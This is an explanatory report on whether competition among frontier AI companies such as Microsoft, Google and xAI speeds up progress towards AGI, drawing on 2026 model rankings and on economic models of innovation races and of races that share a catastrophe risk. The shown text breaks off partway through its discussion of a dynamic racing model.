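# How competition among Microsoft, Google, xAI and their rivals affects the pace of frontier AI development

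## The companies, the question and the measures of pace

A small group of companies builds frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached by a given date. Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, compete with one another and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to build these models. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do about the full range of human cognitive work, though companies define the term differently.

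This competition may well bring AGI sooner, as people often assume. But it also splits chips and researchers between projects that repeat one another's work, and a company can rush a product to market without having built anything new. If competition does bring AGI sooner, governments, employers and safety researchers will have less time to prepare.

### The competitors in December 2026

Microsoft is the hardest company to place because it is OpenAI's part-owner, reseller and competitor. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its stake may now be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and uses them in its Copilot products. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026)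 noted that Microsoft is also a major partner of Anthropic.

During 2026 Microsoft moved towards relying less on other companies' models. In June, Sweezy reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) that revised terms with OpenAI left Microsoft free to compete with it directly. A month later Microsoft was switching some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, as Stan reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). So far Microsoft has competed mainly on price. It released seven models on November 17, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised one for coding as having 98% of the quality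 of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

Google owns the research laboratory DeepMind, runs its own cloud and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on outside suppliers than most rivals do. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described Google as having plenty of small, cheap models but no new flagship. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, had still not appeared. Google recovered in the autumn with the Gemini 4 series.

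Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the chatbot Grok. SpaceX acquired the company before going public in mid-2026, and its prospectus, the *S-1* (2026), lists AI as a business segment alongside space and connectivity. AI brought in $2.56 billion of SpaceX's $7.81 billion revenue in the quarter to June, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The unit was renamed SpaceXAI and later, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026), SpaceXSI, though xAI remains the familiar name. In late September Musk wrote publicly that the effort was three years old, compared with six to ten for its competitors, and could lead within about six months, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026). Two months later, Ehsan's *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026) relayed a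 New York Times report that Musk had told employees the company was falling behind in AI, while the unit was earning large sums by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. The six companies have other ties besides Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. For example, Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, and Musk was one of OpenAI's founders. Such ties make the companies less like ordinary rivals. If OpenAI takes a customer from Microsoft, Microsoft recovers part of the loss through its stake.

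Anthropic and OpenAI lead independent rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Google's best score had been 50 three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published results with the index's latest version. In those October results, no Microsoft or xAI model led any of the nine evaluations. Meta led one, a test of reasoning over professional documents.

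Which model ranks first depends on the tasks used to test it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first while judging it poor at software engineering. The narrow gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is a more reliable finding than the ranking, and it matters more here because a company that is barely ahead has the most reason to watch its rivals.

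### The question and three counterfactuals

Companies compete hard and AI advances quickly, but that doesn't show that competition causes the speed. Working methods and improving chips could explain both, since they advance AI and also attract money and competitors. Measuring the effect of rivalry requires comparing the actual date of an achievement with its date in a counterfactual world without the rivalry. If AGI would arrive in year T with the rivalry and in year T* without it, rivalry brings AGI forward by T* − T years. If that number is negative, rivalry delays AGI.

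"Without the rivalry" can mean several things, and the answer may change with the meaning.

If xAI had never existed, its engineers would probably have worked for other AI companies, and its suppliers would have sold many of the same chips to other buyers. The effect of its absence on the pace of development therefore depends on how much of its money and talent entered the field because of xAI, and how much it drew from competitors. A merger of two existing companies is a different case, because the people and machines stay and the companies lose only their independence from each other.

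Economists and AI researchers use "race" to mean a situation in which each company gains from arriving before its rivals and sets its speed with that in mind. Companies can compete without racing. If customers switched easily and the second company to build a product earned almost as much as the first, the same six companies might still sell AI models but would have less reason to rush. In one respect, the reward for leading today may already be short-lived. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Intelligence Index on September 9. Artificial Analysis found that by November 17, OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15% of the cost per task. However, a company that expects AGI to bring a lasting advantage will not be much deterred by how briefly a lead in chatbots lasts.

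**The same companies under a common limit on speed.** The number of companies and the reward stay as they are, but a treaty, a law or an enforceable agreement keeps everyone below some rate of progress. Pacing means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than a company could. A company that paces alone falls behind its rivals, so the frontier may hardly slow. Under a common limit, nobody gains by going faster, provided that the limit covers everyone who could. A limit on only the six American companies would leave out developers such as the one behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October that model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader. How far a limit on the six would delay AGI depends partly on how quickly developers outside it could close such a gap.

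Evidence about one of these scenarios is a poor guide to the others. A study of mergers is relevant to the number of companies, but a finding that larger prizes speed up research is not, and neither helps much in judging whether a joint limit would hold.

### How rivalry could change the date

Competition most obviously affects the pace of AI development through money. A company that fears falling behind may raise its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) and offer higher pay to bring people into the field. The money largely buys compute, the computing power from chips, data centres and electricity that trains and runs AI models. This spending speeds up AI only if it increases the total supply of compute or researchers. When two companies bid for the same scarce chips or the same researcher, they raise the price but may not increase the supply.

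Competition attracts more resources but also divides them among companies. Imagine that a single company would have 100 units of compute, and that competition raises the industry's total to 180, split equally among three companies. The industry has 80% more compute, but no company can train a model with more than 60 units. Whether that is a loss depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Each of the three companies would need methods 1.67 times as efficient (100 divided by 60) to match the single company's largest training run. Three teams that try different approaches might find that gain sooner than one team would, but they duplicate work if they make the same discovery separately.

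Microsoft's latest base model could be evidence that competition speeds up frontier AI development or that it duplicates work. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of text and other data. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, told staff that the new MAI-Base-2 outperformed the model underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute. Competition with OpenAI gave Microsoft a reason to look for that gain in efficiency. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft's training run duplicated work and did not produce a new best model. The effect on the frontier depends on whether anyone applies the more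 efficient method to a larger run.

Economists call knowledge that one company produces and another uses without fully paying for it a spillover. Spillovers let followers spend less to catch up and save the industry from solving a problem twice, but they also lower the return on solving it first. Rivalry can reduce spillovers, because companies publish less when competitors are reading, but it can also increase them, because researchers who change employers carry ideas with them. Ideas also spread through ownership ties. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman told staff that the comparison with OpenAI's models rested on technical information that Microsoft holds about them.

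Finally, rivalry may lead a company to release a model sooner after building it. Users notice the release immediately and journalists can date it to the hour, so this is the easiest channel to mistake for faster progress.

### Three measures of pace

The most direct measure of pace is the best capability that exists at a given date. This includes models that companies have finished but not released, which outsiders cannot test. A public ranking therefore gives only a lower bound, and the gap between the best public model and the best existing one may change when competition pushes companies to release sooner.

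Even for public models, the measure itself changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on its Intelligence Index. The model scored 57 in October, after the firm had replaced several of the index's component tests. Scores also depend on the effort setting. In the October results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A rise in the best score can therefore reflect higher spending as well as a better model.

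Comparing models across years requires one fixed scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides one by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Small differences on the index are hard to interpret because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scores 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, scores 156.3, each with a range of uncertainty more than ten points wide. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, held the longest lead of any model on the index. Later leaders have lost first place sooner, which fits a more crowded field. But leads can shrink because followers catch up, even if the frontier moves no faster than before, so their length measures rivalry rather than pace.

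Another measure is the interval between public releases, which anyone can calculate but which can be very misleading. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, about one every five weeks, but Fortune reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index at the end of that period.

A company can release models faster without developing them faster. For example, it might release a model in November, finish a better one in March and plan to test it until July. If a rival launches a strong product in April, the company might respond by releasing in May, two months early. The interval between its releases would fall from eight months to six, and a chart of release dates would show AI speeding up, even though the better model was finished in March either way.

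Some simple algebra shows where the two months go. Write F for the month in which a company finishes a model and L for the delay before release, so that the release comes at F + L. The interval between one release and the next is then

(F₂ − F₁) + (L₂ − L₁),

the time between the finishing dates plus the change in the delay. In the example the delay fell from four months to two. If the company finishes the following model in January and tests it for the usual four months, that model comes out in May, twelve months after its predecessor instead of the ten months that the original plan would have given. The next interval pays back what the hurried release gained. If the company shortens its testing for good, every later model reaches the public two months sooner, but the steps between models stay as long as before. And since a delay cannot fall below zero, a company can't keep producing shorter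 intervals in this way.

An early release can still affect later capability indirectly. It may bring in revenue that pays for more compute, or show competitors what is possible. It may also take engineers away from research to work on the launch. These effects count as faster development only if later models are finished sooner.

The remaining measure is the time to a stated milestone. A timeline is the expected date, or range of dates, by which AI reaches a stated level of capability. For AGI, this is the measure people care about most. Nobody can observe it in advance, so forecasters estimate it from models, and it depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. A high rank on a capabilities index does not show that a model has reached a given milestone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None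 of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Many models of racing describe the time to a milestone with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 0.25 a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.25, or four years. If rivalry raised the rate to one third, the average wait would fall to three years. The same calculation applies to an accident or a catastrophe, whose hazard rate may also rise when companies hurry.

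## What economic models of innovation races predict about speed

In the late 1970s economists began to model innovation as a race, usually for a patent. In these models, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it takes the whole reward. Frontier AI fits only partly, since no patent stops a second company from building a similar model. The patent-race models are still useful because they separate two questions that are easy to confuse in AI: how an extra rival changes each firm's effort, and how splitting the effort among firms changes the date of discovery.

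### Two models of a patent race

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models identical firms competing to make one invention. Each firm pays a lump sum for research at the start, which buys it a constant hazard rate of discovery. The winner gets a prize of fixed value, and the losers get nothing.

If the firms' successes are independent, their hazard rates add up. With rates h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, the industry's rate is

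H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

If firm i succeeds at rate hᵢ and the firms' rates add up to H, the expected wait until a firm succeeds is 1/H, and firm i wins with probability hᵢ/H. For example, two firms with rates of 0.2 and 0.3 a year have a joint rate of 0.5, so the expected wait is two years and the second firm has a 60% chance of winning.

In Loury's model, each firm spends less on research when another rival enters, because any given amount of research is less likely to win the race. The industry as a whole still does more research, because the newcomer adds more than the others cut, so the discovery comes sooner on average. This holds as long as a small increase in one firm's research causes only a small cut by the rest.

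A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation under the same main title, changed the way firms pay. Besides a fixed entry cost, each firm pays for research continuously until somebody succeeds. An extra rival now makes each firm work harder. To see why, take the rule for a firm's best effort as Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derived it:

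c′(x) = V − Q.

Here x is the firm's hazard rate, c′(x) is the extra running cost of raising that rate slightly, V is the prize, and Q is the profit the firm expects from staying in the race once it has paid to enter. Winning ends the race, so a firm that wins gains V but gives up Q. More rivals make Q smaller, so the firm gives up less by winning and has more reason to hurry.

A worked example shows how much the two models differ. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 (once in Loury's model, every year in Lee and Wilde's), and firms value future money as much as present money. With n firms, each chooses a hazard rate of √(n − 1)/n in Loury's model and (n − 1)/(n − ½) in Lee and Wilde's.

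| How firms pay | Number of firms | Rate of each firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum at the start | 2 | 0.50 | 12 months |
| Lump sum at the start | 5 | 0.40 | 6 months |
| Running cost until someone wins | 2 | 0.67 | 9 months |
| Running cost until someone wins | 5 | 0.89 | 2.7 months |

Both models predict that more rivals lead to an earlier discovery, but by different amounts. Vickers found it hard to choose between them and sketched a combined model, in which a firm buys its laboratories at the outset and pays its researchers until someone wins. The combined model gave no clear answer about how much effort each firm makes. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since a data centre is close to a lump sum, while salaries and rented chips are running costs. A data centre's owner can also recover some of the expense by renting it out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google.

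The weaker assumption in both models is that the prize stays the same however many firms enter, but AI companies that finish close together divide the customers and undercut one another's prices. In the example, going from two firms to five would delay the discovery if it shrank the prize to less than a quarter of its former value in the lump-sum model, or less than 30% in the running-cost model. Neither model includes the risk that haste causes a disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that risk to this kind of race.

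### When the industry's budget is fixed

In both models, extra firms bring extra money. Suppose instead that the industry has a fixed budget of 100, perhaps because chip production is limited, and that the firms divide it equally.

If a firm's hazard rate is the square root of its spending, a single firm with a budget of 100 (in arbitrary units) has a rate of 10. Four firms spending 25 each have rates of 5 each, or 20 together, so the expected wait is half as long as with the single firm. If the rate is instead spending to the power 1.5, the single firm has a rate of 1,000 and the four firms have 125 each, or 500 together, so the expected wait is twice as long. In general, when the rate is spending to the power a, n equal firms have n^(1 − a) times the rate of one firm with the same total budget.

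A larger total budget can make up for dividing it among firms. With the exponent of 1.5, four firms would match the single firm if competition raised the industry's budget from 100 to about 159. In the earlier example, three companies sharing 180 units of compute would have a joint rate of 1,394, compared with 1,000 for one company with 100 units.

Large training runs resemble the 1.5 case, at least up to a certain size. A company can't train the same model with a quarter of the compute unless it finds better methods, so the chance of reaching a given capability is close to zero for small runs and climbs steeply near the size required. The research surrounding a training run is different because it consists of many smaller experiments, and a company that tries its most promising ideas first gets less from each additional one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026)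 assumes that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. The true exponent could be quite different.

Loury's model allows for increasing returns up to some level of spending and diminishing returns beyond it, which probably describes frontier AI best. If a milestone needs a training run of 40 units of compute, two companies with 50 units each can both attempt it, but four companies with 25 units each must wait until their methods are 1.6 times as efficient. Dividing the industry's compute among more companies therefore slows progress only a little as long as each has enough for a frontier run, but much more once runs need more than each company has.

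### Projects that are near copies

Firms' hazard rates can be added together only if their successes are independent. AI companies train similar models on similar data, so an approach that fails at one will often fail at the others.

Vickers introduced a parameter for this similarity, here written σ, which runs from 0 for independent projects to 1 for complete copies. If n firms each have a hazard rate of h, the industry's rate is

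n^(1 − σ) × h.

The four firms in the square-root example each have a rate of 5. If their projects are independent, their joint rate is 20. At σ = ½ it is 10, the same as for one firm with the whole budget. If the projects are complete copies, the joint rate is 5, and the discovery takes twice as long as it would with that single firm.

The similarity of firms' projects also affects how hard they try. When projects are alike, a little extra effort is more likely to decide who wins, so firms have reason to spend more. But the discovery also comes later, which makes the prize worth less today. Vickers found that either effect can be larger when the number of firms is fixed. If firms can enter until none expects a profit, greater similarity leads to fewer firms, each doing more research.

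Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argued that competing firms choose research projects that are too similar. In their model, two research teams each pick a project, unusual projects cost more, and the team with the better result takes the whole reward. When a team moves away from its rival's approach, it becomes more likely that one will succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this, but the team that bears the extra cost doesn't receive the full benefit, so both stay too close together.

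*The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, finds that fiercer competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. These findings seem to conflict with Dasgupta and Maskin's but are compatible with them, because Dasgupta and Maskin compared two rivals with a planner who wants the best outcome for society, not with a dominant company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be more alike than is ideal and still try more approaches than one of them would alone.

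Competition may also affect which problems companies work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that it draws too many resources to the problems with the highest returns, so that firms solve those too soon. If coding assistants pay best, rivalry could speed up coding ability while slowing less profitable research that AGI may also require.

### Incumbents with something to lose

The models so far treat all firms as newcomers, but Google already has a very profitable business that AI might displace. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) describes the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm would earn with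 the innovation minus the profit it would earn without it.

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, much of it shown next to search results. Suppose, for illustration, that search earns 100 a year and an AI assistant that replaced it would earn 110. If Google has no competitor, it would gain only 10 a year by building the assistant, while a newcomer that could take over the whole market would gain 110.

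This calculation assumes that search stays safe if Google does nothing. Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose a newcomer that built the assistant first would earn 50, while Google's search business would still earn 40. The newcomer would pay at most 50 to be first. Google would pay up to 70, because it would earn 110 if it kept the whole market and only 40 if it lost the race. Google has more at stake because competition between the two companies would destroy 20 of the industry's profit. Gilbert and Newbery concluded that an incumbent may invest to keep entrants out, which economists call pre-emption.

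Both arguments imply that competition speeds up AI development, although they are usually presented as opposites. Without rivals, Google would have good reason to wait. In the example, the threat of a newcomer removes most of that reason by raising Google's reward for building the assistant from 10 to 70.

Gilbert noted that the original argument for strict pre-emption assumes not just a threat but also that the highest spender is almost certain to win and that the winner's patent closes the only way into the market. Google can't close the market to OpenAI by being first. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can also reverse the result. If discovery is a matter of chance, an incumbent that hurries ends its old profits sooner, and it invests less than a challenger when the new product would make the old one worthless. But when the old technology remains a close substitute for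 the new one, Gilbert found plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as an entrant.

Google can also put AI answers inside search and keep showing advertisements beside them. A company that sells an old and a new product together sometimes earns more than a newcomer with only the new one, which weakens the replacement effect.

Microsoft and Meta are incumbents too, and each would benefit if another incumbent paid to keep entrants out. Vickers found that this gives an incumbent less incentive than an entrant to pursue a minor innovation, but that an incumbent has more incentive to pursue a major one because it also risks falling behind the other incumbents. AGI would clearly be a major innovation, so on this reasoning the large technology companies should push hard for it even though each has an older business to protect.

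### Followers who give up

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no firm can be ahead of another, because a firm that has done research for five years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today with the same hazard rate. Vickers remarked that, strictly speaking, these are not models of races.

In a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line, and each can see where the other is. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up, because the leader could outdo any effort its rival might reasonably make. The leader then continues as if it had no rival. Whether a firm gives up depends on the distance between the two, and also on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A company that wanted AGI badly enough and could do research more efficiently might therefore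 deter its rivals without being in front.

Even a very small lead can make a rival drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues analysed two firms whose chance of discovery grows with experience. One firm could do the research at a profit, but two would lose money if both carried on to the end. The firm that starts slightly later drops out at once. Both firms can foresee that the earlier starter will be the first with enough experience for staying to be worthwhile even against a rival. The later starter would then face a loss and leave, so it has no reason to spend anything before that point.

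Fudenberg and colleagues also found two conditions that can keep the follower in the race. If research has two stages, a follower may get lucky, finish the first stage sooner and jump ahead. And if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since a new training method can change which company is ahead and companies keep their unfinished models secret. Google's recovery in the autumn of 2026 fits economic models that allow catching up better than those in which a small lead ends the race.

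The number of companies can therefore be a poor measure of the pressure on the leader. Gilbert noted that in races where a leader can be sure of staying ahead, additional competitors don't affect its pace if they are far enough behind. Vickers found that in races with several stages, firms try hardest when they are close together and near the end. On this view, the near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI should affect the pace more than competition from Microsoft or xAI, which are further behind. But in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert described, a leader with a large stock of knowledge may ease off while the follower works harder to catch up.

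### Why moderate competition may be fastest

Philippe Aghion and other economists built a model in which competition pushes firms to innovate to escape their rivals but discourages firms that have fallen behind. In the model, innovation follows an upside-down U, first rising and then falling as competition gets tougher. There are always two firms, and tougher competition means that they lose more profit to each other when their technology is equally good.

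In a simple model, two firms are either level or one step apart. A leader earns 100 and its follower earns nothing, while level firms earn equal profits that shrink as competition gets tougher. If level firms earn 30 each, one of them gains 70 by pulling ahead, and a follower gains 30 by catching up. Tougher competition raises the first gain and lowers the second, so it encourages research by level firms and discourages it by followers. The leader does no research because the model assumes that if it advanced, the follower would automatically copy its previous step and stay one step behind.

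In a simplified version, each firm's annual hazard rate is its gain divided by 100, and the follower's rate is 0.6 higher because ideas leak from the leader. Each advance of the frontier then takes the time one of the level firms needs to pull ahead plus the time the other needs to catch up.

| Profit of each firm when level | Wait until one pulls ahead | Wait until the other catches up | Time per advance |
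|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (weak competition) | 12.0 months | 10.9 months | 22.9 months |
| 30 | 8.6 months | 13.3 months | 21.9 months |
| 10 (fierce competition) | 6.7 months | 17.1 months | 23.8 months |

Progress is fastest under moderate competition in this example, though not by much. When competition is weak, the firms spend more time level with each other because neither gains much by pulling ahead. When it is fierce, one firm leads most of the time because catching up would bring the other so little profit. The level of competition that produces the fastest progress depends heavily on spillovers. If no ideas leaked between the firms, the time per advance would rise from each row to the next.

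Economists have tested the curve on other industries, but it is doubtful for frontier AI because the economic model behind it assumes that the frontier stands still until the follower catches up. In practice, AI leaders keep improving their systems while they are ahead, so discouraged followers should slow the frontier less than the economic model implies.

### Conditions for acceleration, no change and delay

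The returns to spending and the similarity of projects combine into a single condition. Suppose that one company alone would spend B₁, while n equal companies would together spend Bₙ. With a as the exponent on spending and σ as the similarity of their projects, competition multiplies the rate of discovery by

(Bₙ/B₁)^a × n^(1 − a − σ).

Competition brings the discovery forward if this number is above 1 and delays it if the number is below 1. The table below gives the total budget four equal companies would need to match one company with a budget of 100.

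| Exponent on spending | Independent projects (σ = 0) | Similar projects (σ = ½) | Complete copies (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 159 | 252 | 400 |

Development speeds up only if the budget exceeds the figure in the table. Rivalry is most likely to raise spending that far when a lone incumbent would have protected its old business, when the leading companies are closely matched, and when being first remains very profitable even after others enter.

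The date of an innovation can also stay the same when the number of firms changes, because the total amount of research doesn't change. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, assume that each firm can run as many projects as it likes. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so an extra project adds to a firm's profit only if every other project in the industry fails, no matter who owns them. If a lone firm would run twelve projects, two firms would run six each and four would run three each, with the same overall chance of success. This holds even when the projects are similar. It no longer holds if two successful firms can both make money, as AI companies with comparable models hope to do. Even so, two AI companies that merge might close fewer research projects than one would expect from the drop in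 the number of competitors.

Competition is likely to delay progress when rivals divide a fixed supply of resources. If chip production is fixed at 100 units and a milestone needs a training run that uses 40, two companies with equal shares can both attempt it. If a third company takes an equal share, each has only 33 units, and all three have to wait for better methods or more chips.

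## Models in which racing AI companies share a danger

Many AI researchers and company leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would end everyone's profits, including those of the company that won the race. That danger gives companies a reason to slow down. If rivalry makes them ignore the danger, it can bring AGI forward even without adding money or talent to the field.

A company that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but shares the extra danger with its rivals. Economists call this harm to others an externality, and it leads each company to go faster than the companies would choose together. In these models, rivalry speeds up development mostly by preventing delay, so the size of the speedup depends on how long the companies would otherwise have wanted to wait.

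### Giving up safety to finish first

The 2026 models build on a simpler one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 report *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams.

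Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), as long as μ is smaller than en. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity, e, cuts the chance to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

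More teams mean more danger because a team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins. With more teams, each one wins less often, say one time in five, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it did with fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safer when they know less about capabilities. In the same example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know their own and each other's capability, because a leader with a close follower cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later qualified this result, pointing out that teams may also discover that they are far apart in capability, in which case they compete less.

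This older model contains no dates, so it explains why racers accept more danger but not how much time they save. If every team cuts its safety by the same amount, the order of finish doesn't change, and the model doesn't show whether the winner finishes sooner.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which firms' choices affect when AGI arrives. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but slows the firm's progress to AGI.

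The model's main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the industry's total speed. A firm that moves resources from safety to speed reaches AGI sooner, and if it has rivals, it also raises its chance of beating them. Its safety work is useful only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. So every firm shifts resources towards speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

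A simplified example, not taken from their paper, gives a sense of the possible size. Suppose that equal firms share 100 units. The industry's hazard rate of discovery is proportional to its total spending on speed, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the share of its resources that it spent on safety. Each firm cares only about a safe win of its own, and sooner is better. It therefore maximises

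x × (share spent on safety) ÷ (X + 12.5),

where x is its own spending on speed, X is the whole industry's, and 12.5 stands for impatience. A single firm spends 25 of the 100 units on speed. Two firms together spend 38, three spend 43 and four spend 45. Going from one firm to three shortens the expected wait by about 41% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 43%. A fourth firm adds little.

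The example assumes that the firms' projects are independent and that small projects are as productive as large ones. If three firms' projects were half alike (σ = ½ in the earlier formula), duplication would almost exactly cancel the gain in speed. Whether fragmentation makes AGI arrive sooner therefore depends on how much each firm shifts from safety to speed and how much the firms repeat one another's work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why firms would make that shift but do not measure its size.

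They also identified a critical market size, the number of firms below which each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

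For example, suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that each firm is equally likely to win, and that every firm loses 60 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With two firms and a 30% risk of catastrophe, each firm expects to gain 17 (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60). With five firms and a 50% risk, each expects to lose 20 (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60). But a firm that withdrew would still expect to lose nearly 30 if the other four carried on, so it does better by staying in the race.

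In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. In that case, limiting resources through a cap on compute would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous.

### A safety threshold that moves

In the models so far, each firm makes one choice and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Real companies watch each other, which could make restraint easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time.

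A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because the existing AI stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

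A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Pacing here means that both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold. They then run no risk, but their profits grow more slowly than if both raced.

The outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.45 a year, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are 2.5% and 25% a year.

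If the hazard rate is below 2.5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing together would add 2.5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, which for them outweighs the danger. Both firms would consider themselves worse off under a common limit on speed, so neither would want one.

Between 2.5% and 25%, racing and pacing are both possible outcomes. Two firms that both start at the threshold would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a firm with a small lead could stay at the threshold until its rival catches up, and then race. If the rival races throughout, this plan earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to rule out a temporary slowdown.

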